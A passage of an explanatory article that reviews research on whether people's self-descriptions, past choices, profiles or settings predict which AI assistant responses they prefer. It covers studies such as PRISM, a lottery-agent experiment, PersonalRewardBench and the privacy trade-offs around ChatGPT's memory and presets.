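| Priorities, matched to other people's perceptions | +0.02 | -0.11 to 0.17 |
| The person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 | -0.01 to 0.13 |
| Comments on length and other concrete features in other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Which models the person rated highly in other conversations | +0.13 | -0.04 to 0.30 |
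| Age, gender and other demographics, with AI experience | -0.55 | -0.85 to -0.26 |
| A better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Using the best personal information corrected about 13 predictions in every 10,000, while using the better pooled model corrected about 111. Comments on concrete features were the only personal information with an interval entirely above zero. That result could still be due to chance, because the researchers made twelve comparisons without adjusting these intervals for the number of comparisons.

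The better pooled model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Unlike the baseline, it can account for a feature's effect changing with its level or with other features. For example, extra length might help less when a response is already long.

Personal information can lower accuracy because the prediction method has to estimate how each fact changes the reward for each feature. Demographics add many of these effects, most of them probably close to zero, and the errors in estimating them outweigh the information gained.

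Comments about length reflect a real difference between people, but few people make them, and they seldom change which response a person is predicted to rate higher. If Ruth's reward for length is 4.3 points rather than 5.56, she is still predicted to give the longer of two otherwise similar responses the higher rating.

Personal taste also mattered less because some responses from the late 2023 models had obvious faults. Besides the responses that broke off, a few repeated themselves or made up the user's side of the conversation. When one response has an obvious fault, almost everyone prefers the other. Current models make such mistakes less often, so taste may decide more of the choices between their responses, and personal information may improve predictions of those choices more than it did here.

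On the other hand, personal information should have had a good chance of helping in PRISM, because about three in five conversations were about people's values or a controversial subject, where people have more reason to disagree than about a recipe.

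## Describing preferences compared with showing choices

PRISM participants' stated priorities didn't affect the responses they got, so they had little reason to describe themselves carefully. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, gave people a financial reason to describe their preferences well, though the experiment used lotteries instead of AI responses. Each of the 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a sure payment and an 80% chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between lotteries for them, and they could look back at their 13 choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices. There was a three in four chance that an agent's pick, rather than their own, would decide their bonus.

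The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a person's 13 choices and another copy the person's instructions, then counted how many new choices each copy predicted correctly.

| What the agent knew about the person | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
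| All 13 choices | 74% |

A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75%, so Claude probably used most of the information in them.

The gap between instructions and choices is reliable but small, at about 0.4 of a decision out of 13. Instructions provided about two-thirds of the improvement that choices did over knowing nothing. They were about as useful as seeing two choices, a comparison that the formula for sign-up questionnaires could only illustrate with assumed numbers. However, this depends on which choices are shown. Two easy ones, where one lottery was clearly better, were less useful than the instructions, while two harder ones were about as useful.

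### What people left out

The instructions Claude wrote did about as well as the raw choices, so most of what the choices revealed can be put into words, but people didn't write it down. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. People wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value", which combines the two.

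Claude wrote its instructions by summarising choices that people had already made, so the result doesn't show that a better-worded sign-up form could replace those choices. Not every model can write a summary that works as well. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the instructions it wrote predicted only 71% of choices, no better than people's own. GPT-5.4 predicted 74% when it was given Claude's instructions.

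Some preferences are also harder to describe than others. Suppose Ruth takes a sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one. When both chances are cut to a quarter, to 25% and 20%, she chooses the larger prize. Under standard theory, she should choose the same way both times, but many people don't. "I'm cautious" describes only her first choice. Among people with no such reversals, the two agents did about equally well. Among people with four reversals, the agent with the choices had an advantage about six percentage points larger.

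### Who is better off writing instructions

The agent given the choices did better for 46% of people, the agent given the instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Thirteen decisions are too few to tell which people are really better at describing their preferences, so this split doesn't by itself justify letting everyone pick their own method.

The two agents disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, or three or four per person. The overall gap implies that the agent with the choices was right in about 57% of these disagreements. If that figure were the same for every person, chance would still produce a split in which the choices looked better for about 48% of people, the instructions looked better for about 30%, and 22% were tied. That is close to what Ellis and Huang found. Most of the people who seemed to do better with instructions may have done so only because of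 the questions they happened to get.

People couldn't reliably tell which agent would serve them better. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that turned out to be more accurate, which isn't reliably above chance. Always picking the agent that was shown their choices would have been right for 62%. But if the two methods differ little for most people, they had little difference to notice.

The new lotteries were only slightly different from the old ones, and this similarity favoured the agent that had been given the choices. An assistant that had watched Ruth choose between answers about code would find it harder to predict what she wanted if she asked it to plan a funeral.

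### Sixty readers and a questionnaire

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for creative writing. They asked 60 readers about their favourite genres, their reasons for reading and the importance of 12 qualities, such as "skillful and rich language". Each reader then read 100 pairs of roughly 150-word extracts and marked the one they preferred in each pair. Readers who saw the same pairs agreed only slightly more than they would by chance, so accounting for individual taste could improve predictions.

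A model trained on a reader's own choices had a reported accuracy of 75.8%, compared with about 61% to 63% for the best methods that used the questionnaire. Much of that gap may come from how the researchers scored the first model, so it may not be a strong argument for skipping the questionnaire.

They trained that model on 90 of a reader's choices and tested it on the other ten, then repeated this until every choice had been in a test set. In each run, the model went through the training data ten times. They scored it on the test pairs after each pass and kept the best score, which inflates the result. If ten models guessed at random and independently on ten pairs, the best of them would get about 74% right on average.

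Each version of a real model develops from the last, so the ten versions are not independent and the inflation is probably smaller than that. The published figures are not enough to work out how much smaller. Other methods in the same paper avoid the problem.

| Information about the reader | Method | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 90 choices | Fine-tuned language model, best of ten passes | 75.8% |
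| 90 choices | Logistic regression | 62% |
| 90 choices, summarised as a written profile | o4-mini | 61% |
| Five choices | o4-mini | about 56% |
| Questionnaire and demographics | o4-mini | 61% |
| Questionnaire and demographics, five choices | o4-mini | 59% |

Logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature of a text a fixed weight, predicted preferences no better from choices than from the questionnaire. o4-mini, a general-purpose language model from 2025, predicted them better from the questionnaire than from five choices, and adding the choices to the questionnaire didn't help.

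It's unclear whether the questionnaire gave o4-mini any information about individual taste, because the researchers don't report a pooled baseline for individual choices. Their most accurate questionnaire method, at 62% to 63%, starts from weights shared by all readers and uses the questionnaire to adjust them. They don't report a score for the shared weights alone, so it's also unclear whether the adjustment improved accuracy.

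The questions were also much broader than the choices. One reader strongly favoured extracts that reveal character through dialogue, but the questionnaire had no questions about dialogue.

### When people want help with an email

An assistant can also use a description to decide when to offer help. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people who handle email at work to imagine being a project manager at a technology company. GPT-5 wrote 16 situations that varied in urgency, the effort of replying, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. In one, a director needs an updated slide within the hour, and in another, the chief legal officer wants a detailed plan by the end of next month. Each participant saw 15 pairs of situations and chose the one in each pair where they would rather have AI help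 with the draft.

Participants tended to choose the emails that took more effort to write, and urgency made no difference on average. Yet when they ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first. Lai and colleagues turned the rankings and the choices into two simple scoring rules and compared them with a rule that weighted every factor equally.

| Rule | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Choices predicted |
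|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| From the choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The researchers conclude that what people say about their preferences "actively" misleads designers. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Urgency and effort nearly tied, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. If the researchers had made the weights proportional to how highly people ranked each factor, urgency would have got about 29% and effort 28%, so the rule from the rankings would have been much closer to equal weights. The rule from the choices also had an advantage, because its weights came from the same 750 comparisons it predicted, and the researchers describe no separate test. Its lead over the rule from the rankings was 27 comparisons.

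The ranking question, about how important each factor was for an email being "worth drafting", was ambiguous. Someone could easily take it to mean which emails deserve a reply, and urgency is a sensible answer to that.

All three rules also apply the same weights to everyone. If urgency makes Ruth want help and makes Amir prefer to write the email himself, its average effect is zero, although it matters to both. Testing whether people misjudge themselves would require comparing each person's ranking with their own choices, but 15 choices per person give only a rough idea of how much each of the four factors matters to them.

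The emails in this experiment were imaginary and nobody received a draft, so the choices were closer to self-descriptions than those in the other two experiments. The experiment shows that people may answer differently about a specific case than when they rank factors in general, but it doesn't show which answer better predicts when they would accept help with a real email.

### Asking better questions

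If people leave things out of their instructions, an assistant can interview them. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, ran an early test of this with GPT-4 and 388 participants. The model interviewed people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when they thought it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. It asked open or yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for the person to judge. It then predicted their answers to new cases.

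In six of ten comparisons, the interviews led to better predictions than a paragraph written by the user. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph in all three subjects, though the study was too small to be sure of the result for bread. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less so. For articles, open questions also did better than having people label real articles for the same amount of time, so describing a preference can be more informative than labeling examples when time is limited.

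Later systems plan their questions more carefully, as the one Bose and colleagues built does, or combine questions with choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked people to correct the conclusions a model drew from their choices. Participants made 20 choices between films or between actions in a moral dilemma. After each choice, some participants saw three guesses about why they made it, such as that they love emotional depth in a film. One group could keep or remove each guess, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale. The researchers compared predictions from the choices alone with predictions that also used the corrections.

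| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas, 450 people | Films, 449 people |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | -0.7 points |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The -0.7 could easily be due to chance. Corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and helped less as choices accumulated. This makes them useful early on, when Ruth's one choice of a long answer could mean that she likes length, examples or a friendly tone. She can rule out two of those explanations with a couple of clicks.

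Participants preferred the corrected summaries of their tastes in every condition, including the one where corrections didn't improve predictions, so people's approval of a profile is a poor test of its accuracy.

Even a perfect interview would miss whatever people can't put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of a group's preferences this is. They had language models search for criteria that explain judgements such as which papers win prizes and which stories readers vote for. They compared predictions from these criteria with those of a model trained directly on the texts. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in fields such as code and law, but as little as 61% in others, such as creative writing and peer review. These figures cover only shared tastes, because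 the study treats individual taste as part of the noise. An interview with one reader could therefore miss more or less than they suggest.

### When a sentence beats a history of choices

Choices reveal preferences only about things that have come up. If an issue arises in one of every 200 requests, there is still a 90% chance that it hasn't come up after Ruth has made 20 choices. She could tell the assistant her preference in one sentence on her first day.

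Firm prohibitions are hard to learn from choices even when they come up often. Suppose Ruth has stopped drinking and picks a recipe without wine over one with it. The assistant can't tell whether the wine put her off or the cooking time did. Ten such choices would make the wine a likelier explanation, but they wouldn't show that she would reject any recipe with wine, however good it was. She could make that clear by writing "Never suggest alcohol." Ellis and Huang say in their introduction that a description can be as precise as its writer makes it, while a limited number of choices usually fits many different preferences, though their experiment doesn't test this.

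Past choices can be misleading when someone's goals change. For two years Ruth has preferred finished code to explanations, but now she wants to learn to program. An assistant that relies on her past choices will keep giving her finished code until she tells it to stop.

But people don't always foresee how their own rules will apply. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. For email addresses, the written paragraphs led to slightly worse predictions than no information, and made-up examples were the only method that clearly helped. An assistant can invent a rare case and ask about it before it arises, for example to learn whether "never suggest alcohol" also rules out vanilla extract.

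An interview can also make people check less carefully whether the assistant met their firm requirements. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions with such requirements, such as having a smart lock installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Its recommendations followed their answers, but two in three broke one of the firm requirements. One plan let the person install the lock, as requested, but the lock would arrive after two weeks.

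People who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant and spent less time reading its recommendations, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 for people who hadn't. They also accepted more recommendations unchanged, 60% compared with 46%. Some of this difference was justified, because only their recommendations were tailored to their preferences. But they also accepted more of the recommendations that broke a requirement, 52% compared with 39%. They accepted 60% of these when the broken requirement concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it didn't. People who had just told the assistant how they wanted the lock installed were apparently less likely to check when it would arrive.

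## Settings and saved instructions in deployed assistants

A few words describing a person's preferences can shape the answers they get from a product for months, whereas a description given by a volunteer in an experiment usually applies to a task that is over within the hour.

### What users can set

ChatGPT users can choose a preset manner for the assistant. Besides the default, OpenAI offers Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In December 2025, OpenAI added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists three positions for each: More, Default and Less. Users can also write custom instructions in their own words, and ChatGPT can save memories about the user.

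Claude users can write instructions for their whole account or for one project, as Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* explains. They can also choose a style. Anthropic's *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style* lists Formal, Concise and Explanatory, and users can create their own by describing it or uploading a writing sample. A sample shows a preference instead of describing it, though people don't always want to read the kind of prose they write.

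Google and Microsoft have added memory too. *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), from the US think tank ITIF, reports that Gemini can now draw on a person's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. Much of that data is a record of behaviour rather than a self-description.

A setting can reach the model as text that the user never sees. ChatGPT's former Nerdy preset came with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes one of these instructions: "undercut pretension through playful use of language."

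OpenAI also trained its models for the Nerdy preset, and this training unintentionally rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. The metaphors spread to responses for people who had never chosen the preset, and OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026.

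Settings can also conflict. If ChatGPT has saved a memory that Ruth likes serious replies, choosing the Quirky preset may change little. OpenAI says a preset doesn't necessarily affect the emails or code that people ask ChatGPT to write.

### A command and a prediction

When Ruth chooses Efficient, she is telling the assistant to be brief and plain, and also predicting that she will like brief, plain answers to whatever she asks later. If she is wrong, the assistant may follow her instruction exactly and still give her answers that disappoint her.

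In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says that someone read their message an hour ago and asks, "Am I overthinking this?" The Efficient answer begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly answer is that they probably are, but that it isn't a moral failing. Ruth might have chosen Efficient with spreadsheets in mind and still badly want the Friendly answer if she asked this question that evening.

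In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* (2025), Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, wrote that some people want direct, neutral replies and others want empathy, but most want each at different times, such as more empathy about health and more directness in a search. Simo cites the company's user research but gives no figures. If this is right, a single tone for every conversation will often be wrong for most people, unless the model adapts the tone to the subject.

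Sometimes the assistant doesn't follow the instruction. Simo admits that ChatGPT might keep using em dashes after a user had told it to stop, and says that GPT-5.1 follows custom instructions more reliably. In a field study from spring 2025, reported in *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had people ask ChatGPT for their own name. Of the 251 who had put their name in their custom instructions, 39% were told that ChatGPT didn't know it. So if Ruth is unhappy after choosing Efficient, the designers should check whether the answers she gets became shorter before concluding that she misjudged what she wanted.

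### How many people change the defaults

Neither OpenAI's guides to its presets and tone controls nor Simo's essay reports how many people use these features, how long they keep a setting or whether they are more satisfied afterwards. OpenAI has released figures only on related questions.

One set of figures is about reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. ChatGPT users once had to select these from a menu, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, could switch to reasoning by itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of users who used reasoning on a given day then rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The developer Simon Willison (2025), who quoted the figures, took them as a sign of how few people had used the menu. Curiosity about a new model may explain some of the rise, but people who had left the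 menu alone did not necessarily prefer answers without reasoning.

Some users liked GPT-4o, an older model, for its warmth. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. But The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out that the company had brought it back only for paying subscribers. If one user in twenty could select it, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. The people who chose it may also have cared about it a great deal.

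Nerdy's 2.5% is a share of responses, so it doesn't reveal how many people picked that preset or how soon they dropped it.

Many people don't know which settings they can change. In the field study by Wang and colleagues, 68% of the ChatGPT users had never heard of its memory feature, including 55% of those whose memory already had something in it. Designers therefore can't assume that people who leave memory on want it.

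### Better answers, or the pleasure of choosing

Even if a company found that satisfaction rises after people change a setting, the assistant's new answers might not be the reason. People tend to open the settings menu when something has annoyed them, and some of that annoyance would have faded anyway. They may also like an assistant better because they helped choose how it behaves.

A company could distinguish between these explanations with an experiment. It would ask each person which preset they want, then randomly decide whether the assistant uses that preset and, separately, whether a notice says that it does. Here are some invented results, given as average satisfaction out of five.

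| | Default manner | Chosen preset |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Notice that the chosen preset is on | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Satisfaction was 0.4 higher among people who got both than among people who got neither, but the answers themselves account for only 0.1 of that gain. The other 0.3 is real satisfaction that a company might be glad to have. But if Ruth would have got it from any preset she picked, it isn't evidence that her pick predicted which answers she likes.

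The notice would be false for some people. The company could avoid this by showing people unlabelled pairs of answers, one written with their preset and one without, and asking which is better. The comparison would measure only how well the answers fit.

Having a say may itself affect what people prefer. In the experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people preferred summaries of their tastes that they had corrected, even when the corrections hadn't improved the predictions.

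### When people want a personalised answer

Wang and colleagues also surveyed 1,200 people in the US about when they want personalisation. Each person saw 20 questions from a set of 60 and ticked the ones for which they wanted an answer tailored to them. The share who wanted this was highest for "What should I make for dinner tonight?", at 66%, and lowest for two requests for help with Python code, at 21%.

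In the field study, 800 people, half using ChatGPT and half using Gemini, switched personalisation on and pasted 13 standard questions into their own accounts. Seven of the questions asked for five recommendations on a subject the survey had covered, such as films or haircuts. The researchers counted a recommendation as personalised if it wasn't among the five most common for that question.

By this measure, the assistants personalised more than people wanted on five subjects, including films, and less than people wanted on cuisines and dating apps. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people, and Ethiopian food to four.

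The evidence of too little personalisation is more convincing than the evidence of too much, because the measure doesn't distinguish tailoring from random variation. An assistant that picked five films at random from a list of 100 would score about 95% without using any information about the user. Film recommendations hardly differed between men and women, although 37% of people wanted them to take gender into account. Varied answers can also be poorly matched to users. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, two of whom said they were queer men.

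Wang and colleagues recruited the two samples separately and didn't link any person's survey answers to the responses that person received, so their comparison is between groups. It can show that assistants give almost everyone the same cuisines even though many people want something more personal, but not whether the boxes Ruth ticked would predict which answers she likes.

The survey also asked people to write a rule telling the chatbot when to personalise. The most common theme, from 22% of people, was not to personalise for work, while 9% wanted personalisation only for work. Food came up in 18% of the rules. The survey's examples may have influenced these answers, since its two sample rules were to personalise only for food and to personalise for everything except work.

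Many rules were too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required." The instructions that people wrote for an agent choosing lotteries were more useful, perhaps because the agent made only one kind of decision. A clear rule can still be wrong. For example, a ban on personalising work would rule out preparing for a job interview and improving a CV, two of the four requests that people most often wanted personalised. In *Personalization Double Binds*, a later version of the paper, Wang and colleagues add that people's rules didn't always agree with their answers about particular questions.

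On-off switches hide even more about what people want. Black participants rated their worry about stereotyped answers at 6.4 out of 10, compared with 3.6 for White participants, and they also worried more about generic answers. Yet the two groups were about equally willing to turn on each kind of personalisation. A single switch can't record the preference of someone who wants an assistant to consider her background when suggesting recipes but not credit cards.

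Stating such a fact in a request can have a far stronger effect than having it in an account. When the researchers added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* every time. It recommended the film to only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black.

### Forty cents for a memory

Researchers have studied the gap between what people say and what they do more in privacy than in any other area. People say they value their privacy but give up personal data for very little, a pattern researchers call the *privacy paradox*.

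Wang and colleagues asked 238 people with saved ChatGPT memories to share them, and offered a random half an extra $0.40. The memories included health histories, drug use and details about friends' children. Of those offered the extra money, 44% shared their memories, compared with 21% of the others.

It isn't necessarily inconsistent to value privacy and accept this particular risk for 40 cents. Participants earned $12 an hour, so 40 cents was two minutes' pay for copying and pasting some text. They could read the text first, and the researchers had promised not to publish anything that identified them. The results suggest that about a fifth of people would share for nothing and another 23% would for 40 cents or less. The remaining 56% wanted more or wouldn't share at any price.

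If the most worried people were the least likely to share, their self-descriptions would have predicted their behaviour, even though the payment changed many people's decisions. The paper reports only totals, so it can't rule this out.

The same caution applies to its most dramatic result. After looking at their saved memories, 91% of ChatGPT users said they would use the feature, but only 26% chose to keep personalisation on at the end of the study. However, the second question asked whether people wanted instructions for turning it off, and keeping it on was the last of three options. Some people may also have been returning to their usual setting, since the researchers had told everyone to switch personalisation on for the study.

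### What people would pay for privacy

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, compared privacy concerns and behaviour in the same people. The survey, by a researcher at the company Profound, covered 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's maker trains models on what they type.

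Zou counted how many of five protective steps each person had taken, such as using temporary chats or changing memory controls. People who knew the training policy took 0.34 more steps than otherwise similar people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more steps. Zou concludes that protective behaviour depends on knowledge, not concern.

The numbers don't support so sharp a contrast between concern and knowledge. Moving from the lowest level of concern to the highest, a change of four points, predicts 0.67 more protective steps, about twice the difference for knowledge. Concern looks like a weak predictor partly because most people rated theirs near the top of the scale, as PRISM participants did for the most popular priorities. Protective behaviour may also lead to knowledge, since someone looking for the memory controls could come across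 the training policy.

Zou also had people choose between hypothetical plans that differed in price and in how the company treats data. If human review of conversations deters people from choosing a plan as much as an extra $11.20 a month does, avoiding that review is worth $11.20 a month to them.

| What people would pay to avoid, per month | Average | Tasks that aren't sensitive | Highly sensitive tasks |
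|---|---|---|---|
| People reviewing their conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| Training on their conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

Stated concern predicted these choices. The most concerned users would pay more than $15 to avoid human review and nearly $7 to avoid training. But nobody had to pay, and the estimates leave out choices in which people rejected both plans. The dollar amounts are therefore a better guide to what people mind most than to what they would actually pay.

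People would pay an average of $11.20 a month to keep strangers from reading their conversations, yet 44% let researchers read their saved memories for 40 cents. This may be because the researchers asked once, for a stated purpose, while a company's reviewers might read anything users type for as long as they subscribe. The $11.20 average could also combine many people who hardly mind with others who mind very much.

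Someone who turns memory off may still like personalised answers. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, found that people avoided personalised AI partly because they were unsure whether their data would leak. Ruth might turn memory off for that reason and still prefer the answers she would get with it on.

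## Whether giving a model the user's profile makes its responses preferred

Ruth's saved instructions and memories reach an assistant as text about her, and they are useful only if the model uses that text to give answers she likes better. An easier way to test this is to show a model someone's profile and two existing responses, then ask which response the person preferred. A more direct way is to let people talk to an assistant that has their profile and one that doesn't, without telling them which is which.

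### Guessing from a profile

In an early test of using models in place of people to judge responses, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024, *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*) gave GPT-4 and three other models the profiles of PRISM participants and asked which of two responses each participant had preferred. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 72.8%. It was less accurate at predicting people's answers to opinion surveys (63.5%) and their reactions to upsetting news articles (59.1%).

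Dong and colleagues largely blame profiles that are accurate but irrelevant. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't help much in guessing what they like to drink. To see how much the profiles contributed, the researchers cut them to three facts and then to one. Adding up the counts they report gives GPT-4's accuracy with each version.

| What GPT-4 knew about the person | PRISM responses | Survey opinions |
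|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 72.7% | 63.4% |
| Education, location and ethnicity | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| Religion only | 72.7% | 58.8% |

Each cut to the profile made GPT-4 worse at predicting survey opinions. On PRISM, it did just as well knowing only someone's religion as it did with the full profile. Dong and colleagues suggest that the two responses often differed so much in quality that the better one was obvious. If so, most of GPT-4's 72.7% score comes from recognising a good response, and hardly any from the profile.

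The researchers also had the models rate their certainty from 1 to 100, and recommend relying on the confident judgements. GPT-4 was right in 90% of the PRISM cases where it was highly confident. But it was also right in 88% of such cases when it was given only the person's religion, so its confidence mostly depended on how obvious the answer was. A company that kept only the confident judgements would discard many cases where tastes differ. GPT-4's confidence was more informative on the surveys, where the number of confident predictions fell from 480 to 10 when it was given only religion.

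People did about as well as GPT-4 with the same information. When three people read each profile and voted on 300 of the survey questions, their majority answer was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4, so a more skilled reader probably wouldn't learn much more from these profiles.

### Pairs that AI judges disagree about

A fairer test would leave out pairs in which one response is obviously better. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built such a test, PersonalRewardBench, in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They drew the pairs from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. They kept people with at least five comparisons, used GPT-4o mini to select questions on which tastes might differ, and then kept only the pairs that five AI judges disagreed about. The PRISM portion contains 16,705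 pairs from 723 people.

The researchers tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The table shows how often each model predicted the preferred response on the PRISM portion.

| What the model had | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| The user's demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
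| A description inferred from the user's past choices | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples of the user's past choices | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Training on everyone's choices, nothing about the user | 61.7% | 64.3% | 63.5% |

Demographics helped the smallest model by about three points but did not help the largest. Even the smallest model's gain may not come from the demographics, because that condition also used a differently worded prompt. Examples of past choices helped the largest model by 3.4 points.

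The best results came from a model that was given no information about the individual user. Ryan and colleagues trained it on tens of thousands of PRISM comparisons to predict what participants generally preferred. Adding inferred descriptions of each user changed its accuracy by between -1.2 and +0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. A company with plenty of data from its users would gain more by training a model on their shared preferences than by giving their profiles to a model without that training.

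Shared tastes predict well even on the disputed pairs, perhaps because the dispute was between AI judges. Most people might agree on a pair that split the judges. Nobody knows how other people would have rated the same pair, because each participant in PRISM got responses to their own message.

The filter may also have removed some of the pairs where a profile would help most. Suppose all five judges prefer a warm, thorough answer but Ruth prefers a curt one. The benchmark leaves that pair out because the judges agree, even though knowing Ruth's preference for curt answers would have changed the prediction. So the small gains from profiles in the table don't rule out larger gains for people with unusual tastes.

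Past choices lost most of their value here when they were turned into written descriptions. With the largest model, the inferred descriptions did slightly worse than no information, while examples of the same users' choices helped. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, by contrast, Claude's written summaries predicted almost as well as the choices themselves. One likely reason is that the lotteries differed only in their prizes and chances, so a summary could cover everything that mattered. Two responses about abortion or parenting can differ in many ways, and the person's choice doesn't show which differences mattered.

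The examples may have helped by showing the model what PRISM participants in general like, in which case a stranger's choices might work as well as Ruth's. Ryan and colleagues don't report predictions made with a stranger's choices, but they did make a similar swap with the inferred descriptions. They had GPT-4o mini rate whether each description matched what a participant had written about the AI they wanted. It rated descriptions by the largest model a strong match 56% of the time when both texts belonged to the same participant and about 46% of the time when they belonged to different participants. Many participants ask for much the same things, such as accuracy and clarity, so a stranger's description often seems to fit.

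A *digital twin* is a model that is given a much longer profile than the ones in these tests, usually someone's answers to a long questionnaire, and predicts that person's answers to new questions. This task is easier than an assistant's, because it uses questionnaire answers to predict more questionnaire answers. Even so, in the reanalysis by Ahn and colleagues, digital twins predicted people's answers less well than the average answer of the other participants did.

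### Simulated users want what their profiles say

In some benchmarks, a language model plays the users, so there are no real choices to predict. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o in place of PRISM's participants because it needed many people's opinions of the same responses, which PRISM doesn't contain. GPT-4o read a participant's demographics, slider ratings, values and written wishes for an AI, then predicted which response that person would prefer. With about 50 simulated participants for each of 2,262 prompts, this produced roughly 110,000 choices.

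The profiles also affected the options GPT-4o chose between, because another model had first rewritten one response in each pair to suit a randomly selected participant's profile.

Suppose Ruth is in this dataset and her profile says "concise". One model shortens an answer to suit her, and GPT-4o, given the same profile, picks the shorter answer on her behalf. Ruth herself picks the longer answer seven times out of ten, but the benchmark doesn't include her choices. Someone who uses it to test whether self-descriptions predict preferences will conclude that they do, because the simulated preferences came from the self-descriptions.

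In one test, a model given participants' written wishes in its instructions beat an unpersonalised model 61.9% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues' own method, which learns from choices, won 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. But simulated users decided the winners, and their profiles contained the same written wishes, so the 61.9% isn't evidence that real people would like the responses. The method that learns from choices also had an advantage, because the same kind of simulated user made the choices and judged the responses. A real person's choices would be noisier, so ten of them would reveal less.

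Simulated users are still useful for checking whether an algorithm can find individual tastes when they exist, but they can't show whether real people have those tastes.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried their method on 28 volunteers, mostly graduate students and researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of answers so that the system could learn their taste. The system then had GPT-4o revise its usual answers in many styles, such as formal or humorous, and selected the versions that best fitted the volunteer's choices. In 15 further pairs, the volunteers preferred the selected version to GPT-4o's usual answer 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. However, nobody saw a version selected for somebody else. If most of the volunteers shared a taste for one style, giving everyone that style might have worked equally well.

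### Four versions of a model, judged blind

The most direct evidence comes from real people who used personalised assistants. For *PRISM-X*, 530 participants from the original PRISM study returned in September 2025, nearly two years later, and compared four versions of a model:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as Meta released it
- the same model after further training on the preferences of all PRISM participants (pooled tuning)
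- the same model after further training that also learned something about each participant (individual tuning)
- a Llama model with the participant's profile in its instructions (the prompted model)

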